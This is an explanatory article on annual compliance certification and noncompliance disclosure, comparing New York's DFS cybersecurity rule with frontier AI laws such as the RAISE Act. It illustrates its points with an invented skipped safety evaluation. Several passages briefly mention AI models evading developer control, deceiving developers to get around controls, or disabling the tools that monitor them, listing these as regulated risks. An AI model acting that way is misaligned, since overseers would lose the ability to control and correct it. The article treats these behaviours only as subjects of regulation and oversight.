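# Certifying compliance or disclosing noncompliance: reporting duties for frontier AI developers

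## The two filings and the terms they turn on

Some regulators require each company they supervise to file one of two statements every year about whether it obeyed the rules. In a certification of material compliance, senior officers sign that the company met its duties in all important respects during the year. In a disclosure of noncompliance, they sign that it did not, and they describe where and how far it fell short. They also include a remediation plan, which gives the steps and dates for correcting the failure or confirms that the company has already corrected it. A company that cannot truthfully certify compliance must file the disclosure.

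The cybersecurity rule of New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to certify compliance or disclose noncompliance. The enacted frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not contain this full two-way duty. A pending New York bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, would require a senior officer to certify what a developer files, as PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports.

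### Frontier developers and their frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, an AI model using computing power above a legal threshold, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations. The definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes the computing power used for the original training run and for everything the developer adds later, such as fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a company can cross the threshold by building on an older model. Because starting a training run is enough, a company can have legal duties before it has anything to sell.

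Most of the heavier duties fall on large frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at annual revenue above $500 million, and New York counts the revenue of affiliates, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A revenue test can miss a well-funded company with no public product. The sponsors of the RAISE Act 2.0 want to close that gap by covering any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, as StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) explains. The bill was still in the state Senate's Rules Committee in early November 2026, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

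A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, New York's definition of that risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed to the incident in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The framework must cover how the developer tests for such dangers, decides when to release a model, protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and responds to incidents.

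The developer must also do what it wrote in this document, which makes the document a source of legal duties. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, note that a developer that breaks its own framework in California faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's Attorney General may seek the same for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The statutes list the topics but leave much of the substance to the developer, so compliance depends partly on how the developer words its framework. A developer that has promised "appropriate testing" will find it easier to certify compliance than one that has promised a named test before every release.

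### Why a regulator asks the company

Developers run many of their safety tests on their own computers before release and keep the records themselves. Nobody can tell from using a released model whether its developer ran a particular test beforehand.

A coalition of groups told Senate leaders in a letter that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies keep their own safety commitments (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which signed the letter, told StateScoop that much of what regulators know comes from voluntary disclosures or from employees who raise concerns and sometimes lose their careers for it. He added that the outside researchers who investigated a July 2026 attack by AI agents on the platform Hugging Face had only a few days and limited access to company information. These groups have an interest in the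 matter because they campaign for stricter laws, and their claim about meaningful insight is too strong for a state where developers already publish frameworks and report incidents. But there is other evidence that access is limited. New York has launched a public research centre to test AI systems independently, and Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose.

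A reporting duty is a relatively easy way to address this problem. New York's legislature made a similar argument in the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, writing that reporting lets the government monitor dangerous capabilities as they emerge. An annual compliance statement would go further than the reports in that Act, because someone with access to the records would have to review them, reach a conclusion and sign it. The weakness is that the company is the first judge of its own conduct, so the regulator gains little unless a false statement has consequences for the company.

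### The two filings side by side

New York's cybersecurity rule supplies the model for the comparison below.

| | Certification of material compliance | Disclosure of noncompliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer | The same two people |
| Period | The previous calendar year | The previous calendar year |
| Content | The company materially complied | The company did not materially comply; the sections it breached; the nature and extent of each failure; a remediation plan |
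| Evidence | Data and documents sufficient to determine and demonstrate compliance | Records that support the account of the failures and the repairs |
| Recipient | DFS, electronically | DFS, electronically |
| Public? | DFS does not publish it | DFS does not publish it |
| If false | A violation in itself, on top of the original failure | The same exposure for any failure the company conceals |

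The chief executive and the chief information security officer must both sign whichever statement the company files, according to myctrl.tools' *500.17(b)(2)*, an unofficial copy of the rule. If the company has no chief information security officer, another senior officer responsible for cybersecurity must sign with the chief executive. The filing therefore has a signatory who knows the subject as well as one with authority over the whole company, and the chief executive cannot leave an embarrassing disclosure to a subordinate.

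US licences to operate private imaging satellites carry a similar requirement. The licensee must certify each year that every material fact in the licence is still accurate. If one is not, the licensee must supply the correct fact, explain the discrepancy and ask the Secretary of Commerce how to correct the error, according to the copy of the regulation in CustomsMobile's *Routine compliance and monitoring* (2020). The satellite operator certifies facts about its system, whereas a financial company in New York certifies its conduct over a year.

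The difference matters for the RAISE Act 2.0. An officer could truthfully certify that a report on automated research is accurate while the company is violating its safety framework. PYMNTS describes the bill's requirement as a certification "of filings", which is consistent with certifying accuracy alone, though a press summary is an unreliable source for a bill's wording.

### An invented example: the skipped evaluation

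Suppose a large frontier developer releases four models in one calendar year. Its framework commits it to run a structured test before every release to see whether the model can help someone attack a power grid's control systems. In November, an employee assembling records finds no result for the third model, because the team ran short of time and released it without the test. Suppose also, contrary to present law, that the developer has a filing due the next spring under a duty like the one in New York's cybersecurity rule.

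The developer has these options, whose costs a later section compares:

- Certify because the lapse is immaterial. The officers know about the missing test and conclude that it was too small to matter.
- Disclose. The officers name the evaluation and the release, describe how far the failure went, and give a date for the repair or confirm that staff have made it.
- Certify without looking further. The officers sign before anyone has checked the other three releases or asked how the third one got through.
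- File nothing, either by missing the deadline or by arranging the company's affairs so that it falls outside the duty.

If the developer runs the missing test in November, it still has to choose between certifying compliance and disclosing noncompliance, because the statement covers the whole year and the framework called for a result before release. A clean result would be good news about the model, but the people who approved the release did not have it.

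### Which failures are material

A failure is material if it is important enough to change the judgement of someone who relies on the statement. The best-known version of this test comes from a US securities case, *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Regulators rely on compliance certificates, so by analogy a failure is material if a reasonable regulator who learned of it would take a different view of the company's compliance that year. This is only an analogy, because New York's cybersecurity rule does not define "material".

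Some failures are clearly too small under this test. No sensible regulator would care if staff ran the power-grid evaluation on time but stored the result in the wrong folder. The skipped evaluation is harder to judge, and the fraction of releases affected (one in four) settles very little. What the evaluation guarded against matters more, as do how far the third model differed from one that had passed, how long customers used it, and whether a manager chose to skip the evaluation or forgot. The officers have a respectable case for certifying if the third model was a light revision of one that had passed the same evaluation a month earlier, but almost none if it was the most capable model the company had ever built.

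Fixing a failure quickly is not much of a defence either. A material failure to comply with any section of New York's cybersecurity rule for a single 24-hour period is a violation under the clause in myctrl.tools' *500.20(b)(2)*.

The word "material" also has another use in the frontier AI laws. New York's law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm, where "material" describes the danger to the public. A developer can commit a material breach of its framework even if its model turns out to pose no such danger.

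### What a signatory must check

Reasonable inquiry is the investigation that a careful person would make before signing. For example, under a federal rule on deposit insurance in the eCFR, the government's online code, a bank's chief executive or chief operating officer certifies to the best of his or her knowledge and belief "after due inquiry". The officer must also confirm that the bank tested its information technology system in the past twelve months and that the tests indicate compliance. The mandatory test sets a minimum for "due inquiry", which would be vague by itself.

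An older form for New York's cybersecurity rule, preserved in Shipman & Goodwin's *Certification of Compliance*, was looser because it let the signatory decide how much to review. The board or a senior officer stated that they had reviewed reports, certifications and opinions from employees, vendors and others "as necessary", and then certified compliance to the best of their knowledge.

A frontier developer would naturally start with its framework, listing every commitment that fell due during the year and asking for the record that shows each was performed. National Law Review gives similar advice for New York's Act, where it advises developers to assign an owner to each commitment and preserve the evidence. The power-grid evaluation should have produced four results, one for each release, and a person who looked for them would notice that one was missing, so ignorance of this lapse would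 be hard to excuse. Once the employee has found the gap, a careful signatory would also have to check the remaining evaluations for all four models, because a known failure is a reason to suspect others, and find out why nobody stopped the release.

### Three standards for one false certificate

If the lapse was material and the chief executive certified compliance anyway, the certificate is false. Whether she violated the law depends on the standard of liability and on what she knew and did.

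| What the chief executive did | Knowledge standard | Reasonable-inquiry standard | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the November finding, judged it serious, and signed | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Never heard of the finding and never asked for the test records | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| Checked the records carefully, but an employee had forged the missing result | No violation | No violation | Violation |

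Under a knowledge standard, the regulator must prove that the executive knew the statement was false. US courts generally treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as a form of knowledge, so she gains no protection by ordering her staff to keep bad news from her. The standard does protect her if she merely lacked curiosity. It may protect the company less, because courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work.

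Under a reasonable-inquiry standard, her liability depends on her diligence rather than her state of mind. California's ban on false statements about frameworks is close to this standard because it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Under strict liability, she is liable if the statement is false, and her care can affect only the size of the penalty.

The wording of the certificate matters as much as the penalty clause. An officer who certifies that the company complied "to the best of my knowledge" claims less than one who certifies that it complied. If the company skipped a required test without her knowledge, her qualified statement may still be true.

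### Documents that resemble the filings

Frontier developers already send regulators several documents that a newcomer could mistake for a compliance statement. Few of them would show that the evaluation was skipped.

In New York, an incident report gives the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description and whether the developer's internal use of a model was involved, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The developer has 72 hours to file in New York and 15 days in California. These reports are only for critical safety incidents. California's list of them, as given in Kodama and Chen, includes deaths or injuries from loss of control and models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but it doesn't include a missing test that hurt nobody.

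A registration statement gives the developer's identity, ownership and contacts. New York and Illinois call it a "disclosure statement", which is confusing because it contains nothing about compliance. In New York a large frontier developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the ownership of a model or other reported information changes.

A developer publishes a transparency report about a model at or before the model's release. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* lists the contents: release date, intended uses, restrictions and, for a large developer, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The skipped evaluation could do damage here months before any annual certificate falls due. If staff copied the summary from the previous release, the developer has told the public about a test that it never ran.

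In a compliance audit, an outsider examines whether the developer followed its framework. Illinois will require such audits under a law that takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The federal FRONTIER Act would require one every year, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). An auditor who compared the framework with the release records could find the missing test regardless of what the officers had signed. But a developer could pass every compliance audit, and truthfully certify every year, under a framework that required too little. The FRONTIER Act also provides for a separate "assessment", defined in the bill's text (Rep. Trahan's office, *The Frontier Act*) as a licensed outsider's review of whether the framework and the developer's practices are adequate.

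## New York's cybersecurity rule: certify or acknowledge noncompliance

The cybersecurity rule of New York's Department of Financial Services is Part 500 of title 23 of the state's regulations. It applies to any person or company that needs a licence, charter or similar permission under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws, from global banks to insurance agencies with a handful of staff. The Department, which will also receive frontier developers' filings under the RAISE Act, rewrote the annual reporting duty in NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023). (DFS and NYDFS are two abbreviations for the same department.)

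### The text of section 500.17(b)

Each covered company must file by 15 April on an electronic form from the Department's website. The filing covers the previous calendar year, so the company has three and a half months after the year ends to decide which statement it can truthfully make.

A certificate of material compliance must be based on "data and documentation sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate such material compliance". Where necessary, this includes documents from employees, outside vendors and others. A chief executive may therefore rely on a written report from a department head or from the firm that runs the company's servers.

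A company that cannot certify files the disclosure, which the rule calls an acknowledgment of noncompliance. The company must identify every section that it materially breached, so it has to review its compliance with the whole rule whichever form it files. Suppose a bank knows that it failed to encrypt a database of customer records but hasn't noticed that it also missed its annual penetration test (a simulated attack on its own systems). If it reports only the encryption failure, its acknowledgment is incomplete.

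The filing duty sets no deadline for the repair, and DFS does not have to approve the remediation plan. A company could report the same failure two years in a row, with a later completion date the second time. That would be risky because the underlying failure remains a violation and DFS considers past violations when it sets a penalty.

The company must keep the records supporting either filing for five years and produce them when DFS asks. These records include a list of every area, system and process that needed material improvement, with the fixes made and planned. Because companies that certify must also keep this list, an examiner who finds serious weaknesses on it can ask why the officers thought the company was still in material compliance.

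A certificate could also conflict with the written report that the chief information security officer (CISO) must give the board at least once a year. That report has to cover plans for fixing material inadequacies. A CISO who reports such an inadequacy in October and signs a certificate the following April needs a good explanation, which may be that the security programme meets the rule's minimum but is still too weak for that particular company.

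### Signatures and exemptions in small companies

The value of a second signature depends on the company. A CISO may work for an affiliate or an outside service provider, so one signatory may not be an employee of the company. The second signature adds no check when one person signs twice, as can happen in a small insurance agency. *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a guide from the insurance agents' trade association Big I New York, says that an owner who both runs the agency and looks after its cybersecurity signs in both spaces.

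Small companies still have to file, even if they qualify for the rule's limited exemption. A company qualifies if it has fewer than 20 employees and contractors, less than $7.5 million in annual revenue for three years, or less than $15 million in assets. The exemption removes several duties, such as appointing a CISO and running penetration tests, but section 500.17, which contains the filing requirement, still applies. Big I New York says exempt companies certify compliance or acknowledge noncompliance only for the sections that apply to them. The association says 92% of its members qualify for the exemption.

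Some people are exempt from the whole rule, including employees covered by their employer's cybersecurity programme. They file neither annual form, but they must send DFS a notice of exemption within 30 days of determining that they qualify. DFS therefore has a record of many of the people who are legitimately excused from filing, which should make it easier to notice those who failed to file. A company that loses an exemption has 180 days to comply with the requirements that now apply to it.

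### Records instead of reasonable inquiry

A reasonable inquiry standard tests the signatory's effort, whereas New York's standard mainly tests the company's records, so an officer can meet either standard without meeting the other.

Suppose the invented developer from the previous section ran all four power-grid evaluations but lost the result of one. The chief executive interviews the team, finds their accounts consistent and concludes that the test took place. She has made a reasonable inquiry, but under a standard like New York's she might still be unable to certify, because she needs documents that demonstrate compliance. She could ask the staff to write down what they remember, since the rule accepts documents from employees, but a regulator might give little weight to statements written months later for this purpose.

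If the lost result is important enough, neither form fits her situation well. She cannot demonstrate material compliance, but she believes the developer complied, so she cannot honestly say that it did not. The cleanest solution is to make record-keeping a separate duty, so that the company can acknowledge the missing record without admitting that it skipped the test. Part 500 has a similar duty, which requires companies to keep supporting documents for five years.

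An executive who relies on a convincing forged test result has inquired reasonably, but no one can "accurately determine" from a forgery whether the company complied. Section 500.17(b) contains no good-faith exception. Good faith is one of the factors the rule requires DFS to weigh when it sets a penalty, so it would be more likely to reduce a fine than to excuse the certificate.

The 2017 form, which Shipman & Goodwin preserved, had signatories certify compliance only to the best of their knowledge. The amended section has no such phrase, although it leaves the exact wording of the certification to the form on the Department's website.

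A standard based on documents suits an examiner, who can read a file years later but would struggle to work out how carefully an executive had considered it. It also favours duties that are easy to document. A company can prove that it held a training session much more easily than it can prove that employees learnt anything.

### One form until the end of 2023

Part 500 took effect on 1 March 2017, and the first certificates were due on 15 February 2018. In 2020, DFS moved the annual deadline to 15 April, according to Big I New York's *NY Cybersecurity Regulation*. Until the end of 2023, the only annual statement was a certificate of compliance. A company that could not truthfully sign it had no equivalent form for reporting noncompliance, and if it sent nothing, DFS could not tell whether it had serious security problems or had forgotten the deadline.

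Under the original rule, a company that had identified systems needing material improvement had to document them and the planned repairs, and keep the documents ready for inspection. DFS would see them only if it asked. Under the acknowledgment requirement, a company with material failures must tell DFS about them every spring.

The amendment also changed what a company certifies. The old text called for a statement "covering the prior calendar year" that the company "is in compliance", so a company could argue that it was allowed to certify if it had fixed everything by the day it signed. Under the new text, the company certifies that it materially complied *during* the prior year, which makes that argument much harder for serious failures. The word "materially" allows a company to certify despite minor failures.

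The Department published an informal draft of the amendment in July 2022, a formal proposal that November and a revised proposal in June 2023, and it considered more than 1,200 comments, according to Privacy Security Academy's *NY DFS Amended Cybersecurity Regulation Overview* (2024). It adopted the amendment on 1 November 2023. The first filing that offered both forms was due on 15 April 2024 and covered calendar year 2023, as BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?* explains. Most of that year had passed before the new wording became law, so companies had to assess their compliance using records they had kept with the old certificate in mind.

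### What the trade groups objected to

Two financial trade groups wrote the most detailed objections to the new filing. SIFMA represents securities firms, investment banks and asset managers, and the Bank Policy Institute (BPI) represents large banks. In their joint letter of January 2023, *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies*, they objected to, among other things, the draft's treatment of short lapses. Under that draft, failing to comply with any section for 24 hours was a violation, whether or not the failure was material. The groups gave the examples of a software update that temporarily misconfigures some employees' multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and a server that drops out of the company's vulnerability scans after a system change. They feared that a company would have to track every such lapse and admit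 noncompliance over problems it had fixed months earlier.

DFS compromised by limiting the 24-hour clause to material failures, but it did not accept their proposal that a company should acknowledge only the gaps still open when it files. A bank that left customer accounts exposed until June and then fixed the problem must still report it the following April if the failure was material. This seems right for a rule about conduct over a year, because if companies could leave out failures they had fixed before April, the filing would not show DFS how long customers had been at risk.

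The trade groups also warned in January that a description of a company's security gaps "could essentially provide a roadmap" for an attack if it leaked, and they questioned DFS's own data security. At the time, the draft required companies to identify in the acknowledgment all the areas, systems and processes that needed material improvement. DFS dropped this requirement in June 2023, and under the final rule companies keep that list in their own files. SIFMA and BPI wrote again in August, asking DFS to drop the description of the nature and extent of noncompliance as well, but DFS refused.

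The roadmap argument is strongest while a gap remains open, because an attacker learns little of immediate use from a description of a weakness the company has already repaired. It is also a better reason for keeping the filing confidential than for removing detail from it. If companies reported only section numbers, DFS could not tell a bank with one misconfigured system from a bank with no working authentication, and would have to contact both to find out.

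### Who should sign

SIFMA and BPI argued in January that chief executives are often "a few degrees removed" from the cybersecurity programme. They wrote that if the CISO's certification simply fed into the chief executive's, the chief executive's would become a "paper-pushing exercise". In August they proposed that whichever senior manager the CISO reports to should certify instead of the chief executive.

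In its assessment of public comments, the Department replied that it wanted both the person in charge of cybersecurity and the person in charge of the business to "sign and be involved with cybersecurity compliance". In *Reading the Fine Print*, Levine compares this requirement with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer both certify its financial statements. He also points out that the Department is inconsistent, because its rule on monitoring financial transactions accepts a certification from the board or a single senior officer.

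The June 2023 draft defined a CISO as someone able to direct sufficient resources to cybersecurity. SIFMA and BPI objected that inadequate funding is often not the CISO's fault, and the final definition omits this condition. The board must instead confirm that management has allocated enough resources. The CISO therefore signs a statement about a programme whose budget he or she may not control, which strengthens the case for making the chief executive sign too.

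### The refusal of a safe harbor

Some commenters wanted a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability under certain conditions, for violations the company had not discovered when it certified. Others wanted an acknowledgment of noncompliance to prevent enforcement if the company had finished its repairs on schedule or was still making them.

DFS refused to grant this protection. In a reply quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Revised Proposed Second Amendment to Regulation 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), it said an acknowledgment could describe very serious flaws that put the company and others at risk. It added that protection might encourage many companies to file acknowledgments "out of an abundance of caution" and escape enforcement for violations examiners had found.

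The second part of this answer is a good argument against complete immunity. With immunity, a company that had neglected its security for years could wait for an examination, file an acknowledgment and owe nothing. But the argument doesn't rule out a smaller reward, such as a fixed reduction in the penalty for a company that reports a failure before DFS finds it. The final rule has no such reduction. It lists sixteen factors for setting penalties, including cooperation with an investigation, good faith, and whether the company gave false or misleading information. DFS could use several of these to favour a company that had filed an honest acknowledgment, but a lawyer advising the company beforehand could not say how much the filing would reduce the penalty.

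The Chamber wanted a different kind of safe harbor, one that would protect companies able to demonstrate compliance from liability, including in private lawsuits after a cyberattack. It complained that DFS had answered a question about compliant companies by discussing noncompliant ones. That complaint is fair, but the Chamber's proposal would make certificates more valuable to companies and therefore make signing a false one more tempting. DFS would need to check certificates much more closely before courts could safely treat them as a defense.

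The table sets the main requests beside the final text.

| What the trade groups wanted | What DFS adopted |
|---|---|
| Limit the 24-hour clause to material failures | Adopted |
| Acknowledge only gaps still open at the time of filing | Rejected: the filing covers the whole previous year |
| Keep the list of weak systems out of the acknowledgment | Adopted: the company keeps the list in its records |
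| Remove the description of the nature and extent of noncompliance | Rejected |
| Let another senior manager sign in place of the chief executive | Rejected |
| Remove the CISO's power over resources from the definition | Adopted: the board confirms that resources are sufficient |
| Delay the new filing until 2025 | Rejected: the first was due in April 2024 |
| Provide a safe harbor | Rejected |

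DFS also told commenters that "nowhere does Part 500 require perfect compliance". Levine calls this perhaps the most helpful remark in the assessment and hopes DFS will heed it. The final text supports the remark for the annual filing, but less clearly for penalties. One clause still treats a failure to prevent unauthorised access to private information "due to noncompliance with any section" as a violation. SIFMA and BPI asked DFS to add "material" there, but it did not. A company could therefore truthfully certify that it materially complied and later be penalised because a minor breach of the rule let an intruder in.

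### Penalties for improper certificates

DFS has enforced the certification duty through consent orders, which are settlements where it sets out its findings and the company agrees to a penalty. The best-known orders concern certificates filed under the original one-form rule.

| Company and date of order | Years certified | What DFS found | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services, March 2021 | 2019 | No comprehensive risk assessment; an email breach that the company did not report | $1.5 million |
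| National Securities, April 2021 | 2019 | Incomplete multi-factor authentication; two of four breaches not properly reported | $3 million |
| First Unum and Paul Revere, May 2021 | 2018 | Incomplete multi-factor authentication | $1.8 million |
| Carnival, June 2022 | 2018 to 2020 | Missing multi-factor authentication, late reporting and inadequate staff training | $5 million |
| EyeMed, October 2022 | Several years | An email account with a shared password and no multi-factor authentication; no adequate risk assessment | $4.5 million |

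Residential Mortgage Services falsely certified compliance for 2019. That year, an intruder had got into the email account of an employee who handled mortgage applicants' personal data. The company had not told DFS or properly investigated whose data the intruder could have seen. DFS learned of the breach in 2020 during a routine examination, and would have had no reason to ask about it based on the certificate alone.

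Carnival, the cruise company, was subject to the rule because it held New York licences to sell insurance. It suffered four cybersecurity incidents between 2019 and 2021, including two ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. It had certified compliance throughout, though it lacked the authentication controls the rule required. Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, paid $2 million in August 2025 in a similar case that began with a fraudulent email in 2021.

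A company's certificate can also be false because of work done by another company in its group. The Department's 2022 order against Robinhood Crypto found that the company should not have certified compliance for 2019. It relied on its parent and an affiliate for much of its compliance work, and their programmes did not meet New York's requirements. Levine notes that Robinhood Crypto's chief compliance officer reported to a director of product operations and had no formal reporting role with the parent's board. The total penalty was $30 million, but the order also covered serious failures in the company's controls against money laundering.

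These figures do not show how much of each penalty was for the false certificate, because each order sets a single sum for all the violations. The companies had also exposed customers' data, missed reporting deadlines or neglected basic controls. The certificate may have added far more to some penalties than to others.

Most of the orders also involve a requirement that is easy to check, which is multi-factor authentication on a company's email system. A company without it could not certify compliance unless its CISO had approved an equivalent control in writing. A certificate about a vague duty would be harder to prove false. The orders in the table also give little guidance on how large a failure must be to count as "material", because the certificates predate the amendment that introduced the word.

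Nearly all of these investigations began with a breach or an examination, so a company that falsely certified and avoided both might never have been questioned about it. The orders show that DFS will punish an improper certification once it has another reason to investigate, but they are weaker evidence that DFS can detect one from the filing alone.

### Confidentiality and personal liability

DFS doesn't publish individual filings, and Section 500.18 preserves the exemptions from public disclosure that other state and federal laws already provide. But the section does not stop DFS from using an acknowledgment against the company that filed it. If DFS opened a case and settled it, the consent order, including its account of what the company did wrong, would normally be public.

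The U.S. Chamber of Commerce contrasted this with the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which it said prevents federal and state governments from using submitted reports to regulate the companies that sent them, and preserves legal privileges and trade-secret protection. DFS answered that section 500.18 has similar language on exemption from disclosure. That reply covers public access to the filings but not the company's exposure to its own regulator, which is the greater concern for a company deciding whether to admit a failure. Companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination under US law, so they can't refuse to file on that ground.

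Section 500.17(b) requires two named people to sign but sets no special penalty for them, and the factors for setting penalties mostly concern the company's conduct and resources. In the cases above, the companies paid. An officer who knowingly signs a false statement could be prosecuted, because New York's Penal Law makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement. An officer who signs carelessly is more likely to lose a job than to face prosecution, though DFS says the rule does not limit its authority under other laws.

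### How many companies file each form

There appear to be no published figures for how many companies certify, acknowledge noncompliance or file neither. There is also no known case of DFS penalising a company because of what it admitted in an acknowledgment. Little follows from the lack of a known case, because the form is recent, investigations take years, and DFS could use an acknowledgment as a lead without mentioning it in the eventual order.

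Counts of certifications and acknowledgments would help settle the disagreement about safe harbors. If almost every company certified, including companies that later turned out to have serious gaps, that would suggest that fear of enforcement keeps companies from acknowledging noncompliance. Many acknowledgments of trivial failures would support the Department's worry that companies file them out of caution.

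Advice to small insurance agencies seems to lean toward acknowledging noncompliance. Big I New York's *cyber reg FAQs* directs members to a checklist of the requirements that apply to them and tells them to certify if every answer is yes, and otherwise to file the acknowledgment. This is simpler than the rule, which would let an agency certify despite an immaterial failure. An agency owner without a lawyer may prefer a checklist to a judgement about materiality, and an unnecessary acknowledgment would probably do little harm to an agency that DFS has little reason to pursue. A large bank has more to lose from an admission and more lawyers who can argue that a failure was immaterial.

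## New York's RAISE Act: registration and reports to the same regulator

The Department of Financial Services will also administer New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Department's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will do the work.

### No certification rule so far

DIGIT does not appear to have proposed or adopted any rule requiring frontier developers to certify compliance or disclose noncompliance. The National Law Review guide to the Act covers the Department's guidance on registration, incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, but mentions neither a compliance certification nor a disclosure of noncompliance. The closest equivalent it describes is a step in the online portal where the person filing confirms that they are authorized to act for the developer. The absence of a requirement is a provisional finding, because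 the online forms could contain a declaration that outside summaries omit.

Nothing in the Act's list of contents for the registration statement concerns compliance. Infobae's news report *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) nevertheless calls the statement a "declaration of compliance" (in Spanish), which makes it sound like the cybersecurity certificate.

### What DIGIT's rulemaking power would allow

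The Act lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement its provisions and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Its three examples are information about the aftermath of an incident, plans and protocols, and copies of developers' frameworks. The list is not exhaustive, so DIGIT could argue that an annual compliance statement also qualifies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad.

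A developer would have some arguments against such a rule. The three examples concern information that a developer would mostly have already, whereas a certificate requires officers to reach and sign a legal conclusion about their own company. A developer could also cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down a health agency's smoking rules because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. One of the court's reasons was that legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. If the RAISE Act 2.0, which would require a senior officer to certify filings, fails in the legislature, developers could use that failure to argue against a similar rule from DIGIT.

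DIGIT probably has the better argument if it limits the certificate to the developer's framework. The Act already requires large frontier developers to comply with their frameworks, so the certificate would add a report but no new standard of conduct.

More simply, DIGIT could add a question to the registration form about whether the developer has materially complied with its framework since its last filing. The Act requires the registration statement to contain "all the information required by the office". A developer that answered yes and then discovered a serious lapse would have to correct its answer without waiting for the next renewal, because the information it reported would have changed materially. But the rest of that part of the Act concerns who the developer is and what it owes the state, so a court might find a question about safety tests out of place there.

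Whichever route DIGIT chose, it would not need to create a penalty for lying, because the Act already prohibits a large frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework. The ban has the same good-faith exception as California's, and DIGIT could not remove that exception by rule because it is in the statute. The exception would make a New York certificate for AI developers more forgiving than the cybersecurity certificate, since an executive who relied on a convincing forged test result would have a defence.

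### The duty to follow the framework

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to Mondaq, the amendment reached the legislature on 6 January 2026, passed its second chamber on 11 March and became law on 27 March. It replaced the Act's whole text with one much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical.

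Under the amended text, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects in detail. Besides the testing, release and security topics described earlier, these include the use of outside evaluators, the risk that a model will get around oversight while the developer uses it internally, and the governance practices that ensure staff carry out the framework. A developer could include an annual sign-off by its officers among these practices. The Act would then require the sign-off, but would not require the developer to send the result to DIGIT.

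The developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it. It has thirty days to publish a material change with a justification, which creates a possible loophole. Suppose managers at the invented developer delete the power-grid evaluation on 1 June, on 2 June release a model without running it, and publish the new framework on 30 June. They would argue that the developer followed the framework in force on the day of the release. The better reading is that a developer must comply with the version it has published, because the same sentence of the Act requires it to publish the framework and comply with it. But the wording leaves room for the managers' argument. A change made after the release would not support that argument.

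A developer may also redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A redacted commitment still binds the developer, but nobody outside the company can check whether the company kept it.

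The five-year rule for redacted text is the Act's only record-keeping requirement. New York's cybersecurity rule requires companies to keep the evidence behind their annual statement. Under the RAISE Act, a frontier developer could discard the test results for an old model unless it had promised in its framework to keep them. Developers that follow the National Law Review guide's advice to keep a file of evaluations and approvals will be doing more than the statute requires.

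### What developers must file

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration statement. The developer must give all the names it does business under, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must also list everyone who owns 5% or more or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. Developers share the cost of administering the Act. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public will be able to see which well-known developers are missing, which is impossible with the cybersecurity filings.

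Large frontier developers must send DIGIT a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. An example would be a study of whether a model that writes code for the company's researchers could disable the tools that monitor it. The Department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review guide, though a developer can agree on another reasonable schedule with DIGIT. The duty covers only assessments that have been done, so a developer that skipped one would have nothing to summarise. DIGIT might notice the gap if the developer had promised in its framework to do an assessment every quarter.

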